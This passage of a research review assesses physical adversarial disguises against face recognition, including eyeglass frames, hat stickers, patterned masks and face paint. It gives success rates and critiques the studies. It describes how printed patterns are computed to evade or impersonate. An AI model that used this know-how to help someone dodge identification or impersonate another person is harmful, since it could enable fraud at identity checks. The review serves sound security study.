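| 10 people | White man, 41 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
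| 10 people | South Asian woman, 24 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | White man, 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | South Asian woman, 24 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 41-year-old man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 per cent of his images, but in fewer than half with the threshold. Two of the six impersonations never met the threshold. The wearer who scored 80 per cent for dodging did so with larger frames, but with ordinary-sized ones, none of his images fooled the ten-person network. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person wearing them in its training pictures.

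These networks also had an easier task than a police search. They chose among 10 or 143 names, so a wearer trying to avoid recognition succeeded whenever any other name came first. They had trained on about 40 pictures of each person, including the wearers. The study did not test what a police system does, which is to compare embeddings of people who were never in its training set, often using a single custody photograph.

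The study also did not test whether ordinary glasses would have had some of the same effect. The comparison images showed the wearers without the frames. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the changes in light and distance that a street camera would bring, or ask anyone whether the glasses looked suspicious.

### The better frames of 2019

The team addressed several of these gaps in a second study, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), which they completed in 2019. They trained one neural network to produce the patterns and a second to compare those patterns with thousands of real eyeglass designs. The first network therefore had to produce patterns that both fooled the recognition system and looked like real eyeglasses.

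The new study also tested ordinary glasses, which the 2016 study had not. In digital tests, non-adversarial frames alone made one network trained to recognise 143 people misidentify the wearer 26.87 per cent of the time. After the researchers added pictures of people wearing glasses to its training data, the figure dropped to about 5 per cent. Some of the dodging in 2016 may therefore have come from wearing any glasses, adversarial or not.

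Three members of the team then wore printed eyeglass frames to attack four networks, again with full access to the networks. Two used the VGG design and two the much smaller OpenFace, with one version of each trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Across the 12 combinations of wearer and network, dodging succeeded in an average of 97 per cent of video frames. The 2016 method, repeated under the same conditions, averaged 67 per cent and failed on every video frame in three of the 12 attempts, all by the same wearer.

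The 97 per cent figure counts camera frames, not people who would walk past a camera unrecognised. In five of the 12 dodging attempts, the network correctly identified the wearer in at least one frame, which could be enough to raise an alarm, depending on the system.

For impersonation, the study reports an average success rate of 70 per cent, against 31 per cent for the older method, although the 12 individual results average nearer 68. The average excludes failed attempts. When a pattern did not work, often because its colours could not be printed, the researchers chose a new target at random, and they went through 22 targets to get the 12 results. Someone using a stolen passport could not switch to an easier target, because they would have to impersonate its owner. With a confidence threshold, the average success rate falls to about 37 per cent, and the rate was zero in four of the 12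 cases.

The researchers varied the light from the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop while the wearers kept their heads still. Dodging still succeeded in 96 per cent of frames and impersonation in 61 per cent. When one wearer tried patterns computed without a model of the lighting, his dodging rate fell from 88 to 40 per cent. Turning the head ten degrees away from the camera cut the odds of success against the VGG networks by almost half, but tilting it up or down by the same amount made the OpenFace networks easier to fool.

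The researchers also looked for universal patterns, so that attackers would not have to compute a new one for every wearer. They trained on pictures of 100 people and picked ten designs. With at least one of the ten, 92 per cent of the other people could hide from the larger VGG network and 94 per cent from the larger OpenFace network. But the researchers picked the ten that did best on the test pictures, which inflates the result. They also tested the frames only by pasting them onto photographs. Zolfi and colleagues later applied the idea of a universal pattern to fabric masks.

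To test whether people would notice the patterns, the team showed 301 participants pictures of frames. Participants judged 47 per cent of the new patterns to be real designs, compared with 61 per cent of the genuine ones and 31 to 34 per cent of those made with the 2016 method. They saw only flat images of frames, so the test did not show whether a guard would notice the frames on a face.

### A sticker on a hat

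Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked ArcFace, which compares embeddings directly, unlike the systems in these eyeglass tests. They printed a computed rectangular pattern and stuck it on the front of a hat, leaving the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered. Their objective combined the cosine similarity with the smoothness penalty. They dropped the printability penalty because it made no difference in their experiments.

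Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with a personal sticker. Komkov and Petiushko had full access to the model. They compared each wearer's scores in the hat with and without the sticker, so the hat cannot explain the drop in similarity. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own reference by more than 0.5. The two smaller drops were both for children under ten, who started with lower scores. Only one person still scored above 0.2 with the sticker on.

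Komkov and Petiushko deliberately give no success rate, because success depends on the threshold. They cite ArcFace thresholds from 0.328, at which one in ten strangers would match, to 0.823, at which one in 1,000 would. At least nine of the ten wearers scored below 0.328. At a threshold of 0.823, many people would go unrecognised even without a sticker, since ordinary photographs in the tests by Zolfi and colleagues had a lower average score.

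Komkov and Petiushko compared the stickered photographs with 1,000 other identities, and the closest stranger almost always scored higher than the wearer's true identity. In a search without a threshold, the wearer would therefore almost always lose first place on the candidate list. Komkov and Petiushko do not report how far down the list the wearer fell, so it is unclear whether an examiner reviewing the top 50 would still see the wearer.

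The researchers repeated the test on four of the wearers with eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The scores rose but the attack still worked, although the researchers call this test set "crucially small". They didn't test a sticker with a random pattern, so the results don't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of any colourful object above the eyes.

Other researchers used light instead of print. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), Zhou, Tang and colleagues shone infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record, onto one experimenter's face. He dodged detection in a short video and matched four people whose faces already scored as fairly similar to his in the FaceNet model. *VLA* (2019), by Shen, Liao and colleagues, presented an attack using visible light.

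### Attacking a network from outside

All of the worn patterns relied on full access to the network. Police forces and border agencies don't release their models, so these results don't show how well an attacker without that access would do.

An attacker can query a system repeatedly and use the results to improve a disguise. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues tried this on Face++, a commercial service that they had trained to recognise ten people. It returned its three most likely names with confidence scores, which a search program used to improve the pattern on the eyeglass frames. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. The researchers pasted the glasses onto photographs and never printed them. The method also requires the attacker to see the system's results. A selfie check might at least show whether it accepted the face, but a street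 camera shows no result to the person walking past.

The alternative is transfer, which means using a pattern prepared on a different network. Sharif and colleagues tested this in 2019 by running their video frames through the networks they had not attacked. Of the frames that had dodged a VGG network, 44 to 52 per cent also dodged the OpenFace network covering the same number of people. In the other direction, the figure was only 20 to 28 per cent. Ordinary glasses had already fooled the OpenFace networks in 14 to 22 per cent of digital tests, so the higher transfer rate may be partly due to the weakness of those networks.

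Komkov and Petiushko also found that their stickers lowered similarity on other face recognition models, but by less than on the model they attacked. The other models came from the same public collection as the attacked one, so the test does not show how the stickers would affect a commercial product.

*FACESEC*, a later evaluation framework, tested five face recognition systems and found that knowing the neural network's design helped an attacker significantly more than knowing its training pictures. A developer who adapts a well-known public network may therefore help attackers more than one who reveals the training photographs.

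## The pandemic and the patterned fabric mask, 2020 to 2022

The adversarial eyeglass frames and hat stickers of the 2010s would have drawn attention on most streets, but in 2020 the pandemic made face masks ordinary. Face recognition software had to process millions of faces covered by masks that were not designed to fool it, and researchers could now print a pattern computed to fool the software on something a passer-by might overlook.

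### Plain masks against the software of early 2020

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reports NIST's first large test of face recognition on masked faces. The researchers used 89 pre-pandemic algorithms to compare photographs from applications for US immigration benefits with pictures taken at US border crossings. They used software to draw masks on the border pictures, but not the application photographs, to simulate a masked traveller at a passport check. The test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

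At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3 per cent of bare faces and about 5 per cent of faces with the largest mask, which covered some 70 per cent of the face. Some other algorithms that rejected fewer than 1 per cent of bare faces failed on 20 to 50 per cent of masked ones.

The higher the mask sat, the more errors it caused. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the error rate by about 10, a normally worn one by 25 and one reaching almost to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many errors as rounder ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not say why. Some errors arose before matching, because the software failed to find the face or compute an embedding from it.

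A plain mask was therefore a fairly good way to evade the weaker algorithms, but it didn't help an impersonator, because in most cases masks slightly reduced the rate of false matches between strangers.

Every mask in the test had a single colour. The NIST report lists patterned masks, including those "advertised to thwart face recognition", among what it did not test, and notes that a pattern might also make the software misjudge where the face is.

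### How developers adapted

By November NIST had tested 65 newer algorithms. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, found that the median error on masked faces was about 25 per cent lower than before the pandemic. Some developers improved much more. In one example from slides by NIST (2020), the error fell from 43 per cent for software submitted before March to 5 per cent for software submitted in July. The best algorithms now missed 2.4 to 5 per cent of masked faces, about the same error rate as the best had on bare faces in mid-2017. Others that were good with bare faces still missed 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

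One design that Ngan and colleagues describe first checks whether the person is wearing a mask and, if so, compares only the area around the eyes. Developers can also add masked faces to the training pictures, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did for airport security checks in *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, their older network recognised 80.93 per cent of masked faces, and the best version trained with masks recognised 90.07 per cent. Accuracy on bare faces barely changed, from 99.11 to 99.06 per cent. A smaller network improved from 72.57 to 84.80 per cent on masked faces.

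When both pictures showed a mask, as they might if an airline photographed a masked passenger at check-in and again at the gate, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, presumably because similar masks make much of two strangers' pictures look alike. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept a roughly constant false match rate.

In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security tested facial recognition with real masks and cameras, leading 582 volunteers one at a time through a rough imitation of an airport check. The median system identified about 77 per cent of masked people and the best system 96 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers* reports that the figures without masks were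 about 93 and 100 per cent. A year later, with 601 people, the average across all systems was 86 per cent with masks and 95 per cent without, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

NIST's later results are known mainly through vendors that publicised their rankings. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT "Face Mask Effects"* reports that an algorithm that missed 1.27 per cent of masked faces ranked sixth in September 2022. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises the standings of 263 algorithms on 20 December 2023. The best one missed 0.60 per cent of masked faces, and the lowest miss rate on bare faces was 0.13 per cent. Neurotechnology gives the false match rate for both figures as one in a million. These figures are three years old, and the best software has probably improved since.

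An ordinary mask does little to stop the best software from recognising a traveller who looks into the camera at a passport check. NIST's masked-face reports of 2020 did not cover one-to-many searches or pictures of people who were not cooperating, and street surveillance involves both.

### One pattern for every wearer

Zolfi and colleagues set out to make a universal pattern for a fabric mask. Unlike an eyeglass frame, which is nearly flat, a mask bends around the nose and cheeks, so a pattern computed on a flat picture would warp when someone put it on.

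The researchers used software that estimates the three-dimensional shape of a face from one photograph and unrolls its surface into a flat map, where the bridge of the nose is always in the same place, whichever way the head was turned. The program laid the pattern on this map and folded the map back into the photograph, so that the pattern curved and turned with the face. It also shifted and rotated the pattern at random and varied its brightness, contrast and noise, to imitate a badly fitted mask and an imperfect camera. The computer could trace the final similarity score back through all these steps to work out how changing the colour at any point of the mask would raise or lower the score.

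The objective was much the same as for a dodger's eyeglass frames, except that the average now covered many people. The researchers took five photographs each of 100 people. In each round the computer put the same pattern on a random batch of these faces and adjusted it to lower the average similarity between the wearers and their own stored embeddings. A colour change that hid one person but made several others easier to recognise would raise the average, so the computer would not keep it.

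The pattern also worked on people whose photographs weren't used to compute it. In digital tests it lowered their average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. A mask computed for one particular person lowered it by only about another 0.1. A wearer therefore loses little by using the universal pattern, and doesn't need an expert or even a photograph of himself. But a universal pattern is easier to guard against, because everyone who uses it wears the same one.

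The finished patterns looked like the lower half of a man's face, even when the computer had used only photographs of women. Zolfi and colleagues think this may point to a hidden bias in the models. It also meant that any printed face might work, so they tested masks printed with an ordinary man's and an ordinary woman's lower face. In the digital test, these masks lowered the similarity only to about 0.45.

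### The corridor test

Fifteen men and fifteen women then each walked along a corridor seven times in view of a surveillance camera. They walked once with a bare face, once in each of four comparison masks, and twice in masks printed with the computed pattern, one fabric and one paper. The system had two stored photographs of each participant, plus a copy of each photograph with a plain mask drawn on.

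The researchers set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.38 to give a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent. To limit false alarms, the system named a person only when at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames matched. The table shows the share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

| Covering | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Random colours | 54.76% |
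| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 people. None of the comparison masks hid more than five.

The mask with random colours served as a control, which Komkov and Petiushko's study of hat stickers lacked. It did no better than a plain blue mask, so the effect came from the computed pattern rather than from bright colours near the face.

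Frame counts can overstate how well a mask hides its wearer. The printed faces cut the share of recognised frames to about 30 per cent, but the system still identified at least 25 of the 30 wearers. Someone walking down a corridor gives the camera many runs of ten frames, and one run with enough matches is sufficient to identify them, so a wearer has to avoid being matched for almost the whole walk.

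The system identified one person despite the fabric mask. If every frame had an independent 5.72 per cent chance of matching, a given run of ten frames would contain seven matches about once in five million times. The matching frames must therefore have been bunched together, and probably came largely from one or a few people on whom the pattern worked badly. A prospective wearer can't tell from an average over 30 people whether he would be one of them.

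### How much weight the result can bear

The corridor test was a white-box attack, because the system used the same model, ArcFace, on which the researchers had computed the pattern.

Zolfi and colleagues later tested other models offline on faces cropped from the corridor video and report a similar effect. In their more detailed digital tests, a pattern computed on a 100-layer network lowered the average similarity to 0.168 on a 50-layer network and 0.182 on a 34-layer one, but only to 0.282 on an 18-layer one. A pattern computed on the MagFace model lowered it to 0.065 on that model and 0.255 on ArcFace. All these averages are below the corridor threshold.

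The transfer is impressive, but all nine models in the study used one network design, ResNet, and all were openly available. The attacker therefore always knew the network's design, and *FACESEC* had found that this knowledge helps an attacker significantly. The study did not test any commercial products.

Nobody had built these models to handle masks, either. The researchers partly made up for this by adding masked copies to the stored photographs, which raised the average score of a person in a blue mask from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowered the score of bare faces by only 0.05. But by the end of 2020 some vendors had already reduced their errors on masked faces tenfold. A pattern on the mouth and cheeks should have much less effect on a matcher that compares only the area around the eyes, but the corridor test can't show how well the mask would work against one.

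The small number of participants is less of a concern. For 29 successes in 30, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 83 to nearly 100 per cent. The effect is much too large to be due to chance, but all the participants walked the same corridor past the same camera.

At a threshold that gives a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent, each passing face would match an average of ten strangers on a watch list of 1,000 people in every frame. The rule of seven frames in ten would remove only some of these false matches, because a person who resembles someone in one frame tends to resemble them in the next. A street camera therefore needs a much higher threshold, but it would then also fail to recognise many people in plain blue masks, so adding the pattern would help the wearer less.

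Zolfi and colleagues also argue that their mask would not arouse suspicion, because so many people were wearing masks of every kind. They report no test of this claim with observers, and the argument weakens as fewer people wear masks.

### Painting over the pattern

As a defence, the researchers proposed training the recognition model on faces wearing adversarial masks, but they give no results for this. Their other proposed defence was to detect the mask and digitally paint a standard blue one over it before computing the embedding.

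This substitution raised the share recognised from 0.4 to 65.5 per cent on about 10,000 digital images of 100 people, and from 5.72 to 57.3 per cent on the frames from the corridor. The corridor result is slightly above the 53.04 per cent for people who had really worn a blue mask, so the substitution reversed practically all of the pattern's added effect. The remaining gap to 74.83 per cent comes from covering the face. The study doesn't give the number of the 30 people whom the system would then have named, but real blue masks, with a similar share of frames recognised, had hidden five at most.

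The defence discards image data from the covered half of the face, which leaves the system with no information about that half but stops the pattern from affecting the score.

An image generator asked to remove a mask from a photo invents the hidden half of the face. After a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social media users had the chatbot Grok "unmask" a picture of him. The invented face led people to misidentify him as the publisher of a local newspaper. Cooper and Farid (2026) later studied this use of image generators in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*.

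Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 US senators, then used ArcFace to compare the results with the senators' official portraits. The average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini. In their other tests, two real photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two different people averaged 0.04. At a threshold giving one false match in 100, 8.1 per cent of the unmasked images failed to match the senators' portraits, and at one in a million, 52.3 per cent failed.

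A hundred ChatGPT versions of one senator also varied in score, from 0.29 to 0.54, so the same threshold could accept one and reject another.

In the tests by Zolfi and colleagues, faces in plain blue masks had an average ArcFace score of 0.40 when compared with stored photographs of bare faces. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different and those masks were digital, but it doesn't suggest that an invented mouth and chin helped the matcher. The invented features do make the picture far more convincing to a person, and people made the mistake in Minnesota.

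### Masks that a mask detector misses

Substitution depends on detecting the mask. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested designs that also attack this detection step. Shops were already selling masks printed with the lower half of a celebrity's face, but the researchers used computer-generated faces, first unaltered and then with a computed pattern added.

The researchers searched for 80 celebrities in a gallery of a million images and counted how often the right person was the top match. A separate program looked for masks. The pattern in the table is the more natural-looking of the two that the study computed.

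| Covering | Right person ranked first | Mask detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain medical mask | 73.89% | 90.53% |
| Printed face | 51.46% | 27.74% |
| Printed face with computed pattern | 0.001% | 6.95% |

Without a mask, the right person ranked first 98 per cent of the time. An ordinary printed face got past the mask detector in most images, without anyone computing a pattern to defeat it. The detector's developers had trained it on plain masks, so it classified a printed mouth and chin as real ones.

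The near-zero figure in the last row is for the recognition model the researchers used to compute the pattern. On two other models, the right person came first in 6.74 and 5.46 per cent of searches, against 82.07 and 76.41 per cent with plain masks. The pattern transferred strongly, though again between ResNet-family networks. The study used only one mask detector, and the researchers had full access to it.

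Pandemic restrictions prevented Zhu and colleagues from recruiting wearers, so they printed 20 of the altered faces, photographed the prints, and digitally pasted the masks from those photographs back onto the original pictures. The attacked model never ranked the right person first, and the detector flagged two of the 20 masks. The other two models ranked the right person first about 16 to 17 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as before printing. This procedure accounts for the colour lost in printing but not for the fit of cloth on a moving face, so its figures are not comparable with those from the corridor.

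### Printed masks for impersonation

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *RSTAM*, attempted the harder task of making the wearer match a chosen other person, using printed masks against commercial services whose models they could not see. They prepared the patterns on five research models and started each pattern from a photograph of the target, so the mask was partly a copy of the target's face and partly a computed pattern.

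For comparison, they also pasted the same area of the target's photograph onto the attacker's picture without computing anything. The next table gives the average confidence scores from four services for 500 pairs of people in digital tests. It includes the study's best computed version for each service.

| Service | Pasted photograph | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 66.21 | 74.80 |
| Baidu | 61.98 | 72.90 |
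| Tencent | 30.37 | 52.60 |
| Microsoft | 29.60 | 55.67 |

The computation clearly raised the scores, most of all against Tencent and Microsoft. The study reports average scores but not how many of the 500 pairs passed any service's threshold. An average of 74.80 could mean that nearly all of them passed or that few did. On Face++ and Baidu, a plain copy of the victim's face already produced most of the score.

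Liu and colleagues give success rates for the research models, at thresholds meant to allow one false match in 1,000. A pattern computed on one model succeeded for 63 to 92 per cent of pairs on four others, while a pasted photograph succeeded for 27 to 55 per cent. On a collection of Asian faces taken with a webcam, however, the pasted photograph alone fooled one of these models, FaceNet, in 92.40 per cent of cases. The researchers had set the thresholds using a different collection of photographs, and those thresholds were probably too loose for this one.

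The printed test covered only one attacker and one target, photographed with a phone from several positions. The scores stayed high at every position on every service except Tencent's, and on Face++ some printed masks scored higher than their digital versions. One pair of faces is too few to estimate how often a printed mask would pass for an arbitrary victim.

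## Do the patterns work outside the laboratory?

The patterned masks of 2020 to 2022 worked best against software that their designers had on their own computers. Hiding from a police camera is harder, because a pattern loses some of its strength when it is printed and worn, and because the police probably use a model that the designer has never seen.

### Losses in printing and in transfer

Printers, cameras and changing light distort every worn pattern, just as they distorted the eyeglass frames of the 2010s. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* that nobody can trace a score back through a real printer and camera to find which pixels to change, so refining a worn pattern is far slower than refining a digital one.

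Designers therefore simulate these steps, and an attack's success depends heavily on the quality of the simulation. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked near-infrared face recognition, which lights the face with infrared and so works in the dark. They put marks on the skin that show up only on an infrared camera. The marks fooled a model called LightCNN in 83.49 per cent of video frames when the simulation included the way skin reflects infrared light, and in 18.50 per cent when it did not.

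A pattern computed on one model can fail completely on another. Xie and colleagues also tested an earlier method, which prints a pattern on eyeglasses. They computed patterns on each of four near-infrared models and tried them digitally on all four. The table shows the share of dodging attempts that succeeded on one public collection of photographs.

| Pattern computed on | Tested on ResNeSt | Tested on LightCNN | Tested on LightCNN-DVG | Tested on LightCNN-Rob |
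|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 97.64% | 12.46% | 0% | 0% |
| LightCNN | 39.35% | 98.86% | 82.91% | 15.13% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 37.96% | 94.82% | 96.21% | 22.13% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 36.55% | 66.11% | 56.16% | 61.49% |

LightCNN-DVG is a refined version of LightCNN, and patterns computed on either one worked well on the other. Patterns computed on ResNeSt, which has a different design, never fooled LightCNN-DVG. A high success rate on a second model may therefore mean only that the two models are similar. Across three collections of photographs, patterns computed on one model and tried on another succeeded in an average of 37.61 per cent of dodging attempts and 19.30 per cent of impersonation attempts.

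*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes most physical attacks as either easy to detect or ineffective against commercial systems. Wang, Liu and colleagues write in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (2024) that earlier attacks use visibly suspicious patterns and have had limited success in practice. Both papers introduce a rival method, so the researchers had a reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier ones.

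### The same paint on generated and real faces

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) measured both losses in one study, *Adversarial Camouflage*. They worked at the University of Luxembourg with funding from the country's army. They wanted a pattern of stripes or chevrons simple enough for anyone to paint on their face, and the same pattern had to work for every wearer, as with the universal fabric mask.

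The researchers computed their best pattern using a single model, TransFace, so its results on nine other models show how well it transfers to models that weren't used to make it. Those results slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers chose the pattern partly for how well it did on several of the nine in simulation.

The researchers first tested the pattern on photographs from a set of 92 images of 32 people, using an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the paint. They then painted the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five head positions and at two distances. Each volunteer posed with no paint, with a random pattern and with two computed patterns. The table shows how accurately each model recognised photographs as showing the same person, where 1 is perfect.

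| Model | Generated images, best pattern | Real faces, random pattern | Real faces, best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first version | 0.162 | 0.908 | 0.487 |
| FaceNet, second version | 0.035 | 0.900 | 0.553 |
| SFace | 0.041 | 0.902 | 0.680 |
| IDiff-Face | 0.365 | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| IResNet-50 | 0.310 | 0.957 | 0.801 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 0.497 | 0.971 | 0.907 |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 0.487 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
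| EdgeFace (transformer) | 0.442 | 0.984 | 0.944 |
| IResNet-100 | 0.117 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| IResNet-18 | 0.168 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| Average | 0.262 | 0.949 | 0.802 |

On generated images, the best pattern cut average accuracy from about 0.99 to 0.262. On real faces, it cut accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.802. The random pattern lowered accuracy to 0.949, so about a quarter of the loss on real faces came from simply having paint on the face.

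All three transformers stayed above 0.90. Transformers relate every part of an image to every other part, whereas the older convolutional networks start from small neighbouring areas. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust, but the two highest scores on real faces came from convolutional networks, IResNet-18 and IResNet-100. The paint worked best on the two versions of FaceNet, a design from 2015, and on SFace and IDiff-Face, two models trained on synthetic faces.

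IResNet-18 and IResNet-100 had been among the easier models to fool in the generated images, so the simulation was a poor guide to which models would resist. It ranked the two computed patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between them, which almost disappeared on real faces. The weaker pattern left average accuracy at 0.693 in generated images and 0.828 on real faces. A simpler simulation, which laid the best pattern flat over photographs, had given 0.292, close to the result for that pattern in the generated images. Both simulations greatly overstated how well the pattern would work on real faces.

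Some of the gap comes from differences in the photographs rather than the paint. The generated images started from LFW, a public collection of press photographs in which pose, age and lighting vary. The researchers photographed each volunteer on a single day, in steady light and at high quality, which made recognition unusually easy. The image generator may also have altered the faces more than a painter would. Even the random pattern reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points in generated images, compared with about 5 on real faces.

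### Would a larger gallery help the wearer?

Borsukiewicz and colleagues reply that the paint moved many scores towards the threshold without pushing them below it. Suppose a bare face scores 0.75 against a photograph taken the same day, and the paint lowers every score by 0.25. The painted face scores 0.50, so a system with a threshold of 0.40 still recognises the wearer. If the stored photograph is ten years old and the bare face scores only 0.60, the paint lowers the score to 0.35 and the system fails to recognise the wearer. Raising the threshold to 0.55 would make it fail in the first case too.

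They suggest, but did not test, that the paint might therefore work better against searches of very large galleries, such as India's Aadhaar identity database, where a system must tell apart more than a billion people. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the high threshold that a large gallery needs also makes the system miss more unpainted faces. Only a test that included unpainted volunteers for comparison could show how much the paint adds.

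Several volunteers also said they could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing a computed pattern, but the study gives no count of attempts or failures. Face ID makes a one-to-one check using infrared light, so its failures are weak evidence of how the patterns would affect a search of ordinary photographs.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, for example at legal protests. They concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and would hide a person better.

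### Stronger claims from 2025 and 2026

Other recent studies report higher success rates with less access to the model. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used a printed grey patch on the forehead (GaP). *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used patterns shown on a phone held near the mouth (DiPA). *Omni-Angle Assault* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ultraviolet lights mounted on a hat (UVHat). The table compares these with the infrared marks of Xie and colleagues.

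| Study | Wearers | Access to the model | Result in physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | Similarity scores from ArcFace; none to FaceNet | 63 to 72% of frames on ArcFace, 92 to 99% on FaceNet |
| Xie and colleagues | Number not stated; a 35-second video | Answers and confidence scores from each model | 82.46% of frames, averaged over four models |
| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | None to the commercial camera; patterns prepared on three open models | 48 and 56% of trials for two versions |
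| Yuan and colleagues | Not given in the abstract | Black-box | "Substantially" higher success; no rate in the abstract |

The forehead patch worked well against ArcFace, and computing its pattern clearly helped. In digital tests on LFW photographs, the patch fooled ArcFace 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for a strip of a stranger's forehead and 2.3 per cent for a plain grey rectangle. But Kaznacheev and colleagues had obtained roughly 10,000 similarity scores from ArcFace while designing the patch. Although this still counts as a black-box attack, no police system would return that many scores to a stranger.

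Kaznacheev and colleagues tested transfer on FaceNet, which is easy to fool. The stranger's forehead alone fooled it in 68.2 per cent of digital tests, compared with 86.4 per cent for the computed patch. The two versions of FaceNet were also the easiest models to fool with face paint in the Luxembourg tests. A success rate above 90 per cent on FaceNet is therefore weak evidence that the patch would fool a modern commercial product, and Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one. They also report no physical results for a plain patch, so it is unknown how much the computation helps on a living face.

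The researchers compared the same videos with two collections of photographs. Misidentification was 3 to 7 percentage points higher with CelebA, which covers about 10,000 people, than with LFW, which covers 5,749. This is consistent with the idea that larger collections help the mask's wearer, but the two collections differ in more than size, and both are much smaller than a national database.

Part of the infrared marks' high average success rate comes from one model, ResNeSt. Marks in random places fooled it in 90.91 per cent of frames, so computing their shape and position added little. Across the other three models, random marks succeeded in an average of 31 per cent of frames and computed ones in 78 per cent. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on very little video. Xie and colleagues tested cameras at only one infrared wavelength and warn that the marks may show up differently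 on cameras that use other wavelengths.

The phone-screen study is the most useful of the four on transfer, because Leonenkova and colleagues had no access to the software in the commercial camera they attacked. Five volunteers each tried five patterns per method, five times each, for a total of 125 trials per method. The better version of DiPA made the camera give the wrong identity in 70 trials, while three older methods each succeeded in 30 to 35. One of the older methods was the one used to make the universal fabric mask, which had worked well in the corridor test. The comparison isn't quite fair to the mask, because a phone screen covers much less of the face and can't bend around it.

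Leonenkova and colleagues write that the camera still recognised people who held up a blank screen or a random pattern, though they give no numbers for this. Their own patterns failed in almost half of the trials or more. An attacker at a real door would also have to hold up a phone without anyone noticing. On the commercial service Face++, their patterns lowered the average similarity only to 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 for the fabric mask method.

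Ma and colleagues attacked an earlier step, face detection. Seventeen people wore printed patches on their cheeks in front of four phones, a laptop and a commercial surveillance camera. The researchers had no access to the devices' software. They report that the devices failed to find the faces, although random patches of the same kind did not prevent detection. In a separate test on still photographs taken at 60 centimetres, the patches hid the face from a research detector 97.5 per cent of the time. In a video filmed at 30 centimetres, the detection software found the face in only 3 of 575 frames.

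Ma and colleagues never measured beyond 90 centimetres. With three of six newer detectors, confidence that a face was present rose as the wearer moved away, probably because the camera recorded the patch less clearly. Most street cameras are several metres from the people they film. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a human observer might notice the patches.

### Old disguises and newer software

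A disguise that works today may fail after the next software update. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested how fast this can happen, using disguises created by product designers rather than by a computer. The disguises included patterned fabric tubes pulled up over the face, safety goggles, and hats and glasses fitted with lights.

In the first trial, 14 people walked along a corridor, through a hall and up to a control gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, so the researchers used only the gate when they extended the test to 39 people. They ran the videos through software available in December 2022, and again through newer models in January 2024. The table gives the accuracy of the best system against each disguise for the 22 white participants.

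| Disguise | Software of December 2022 | Models tested in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric with lines | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Fabric with blobs | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Fabric with crosses | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Safety goggles | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Hat lighting the face from above | 0.55 | 0.45 |

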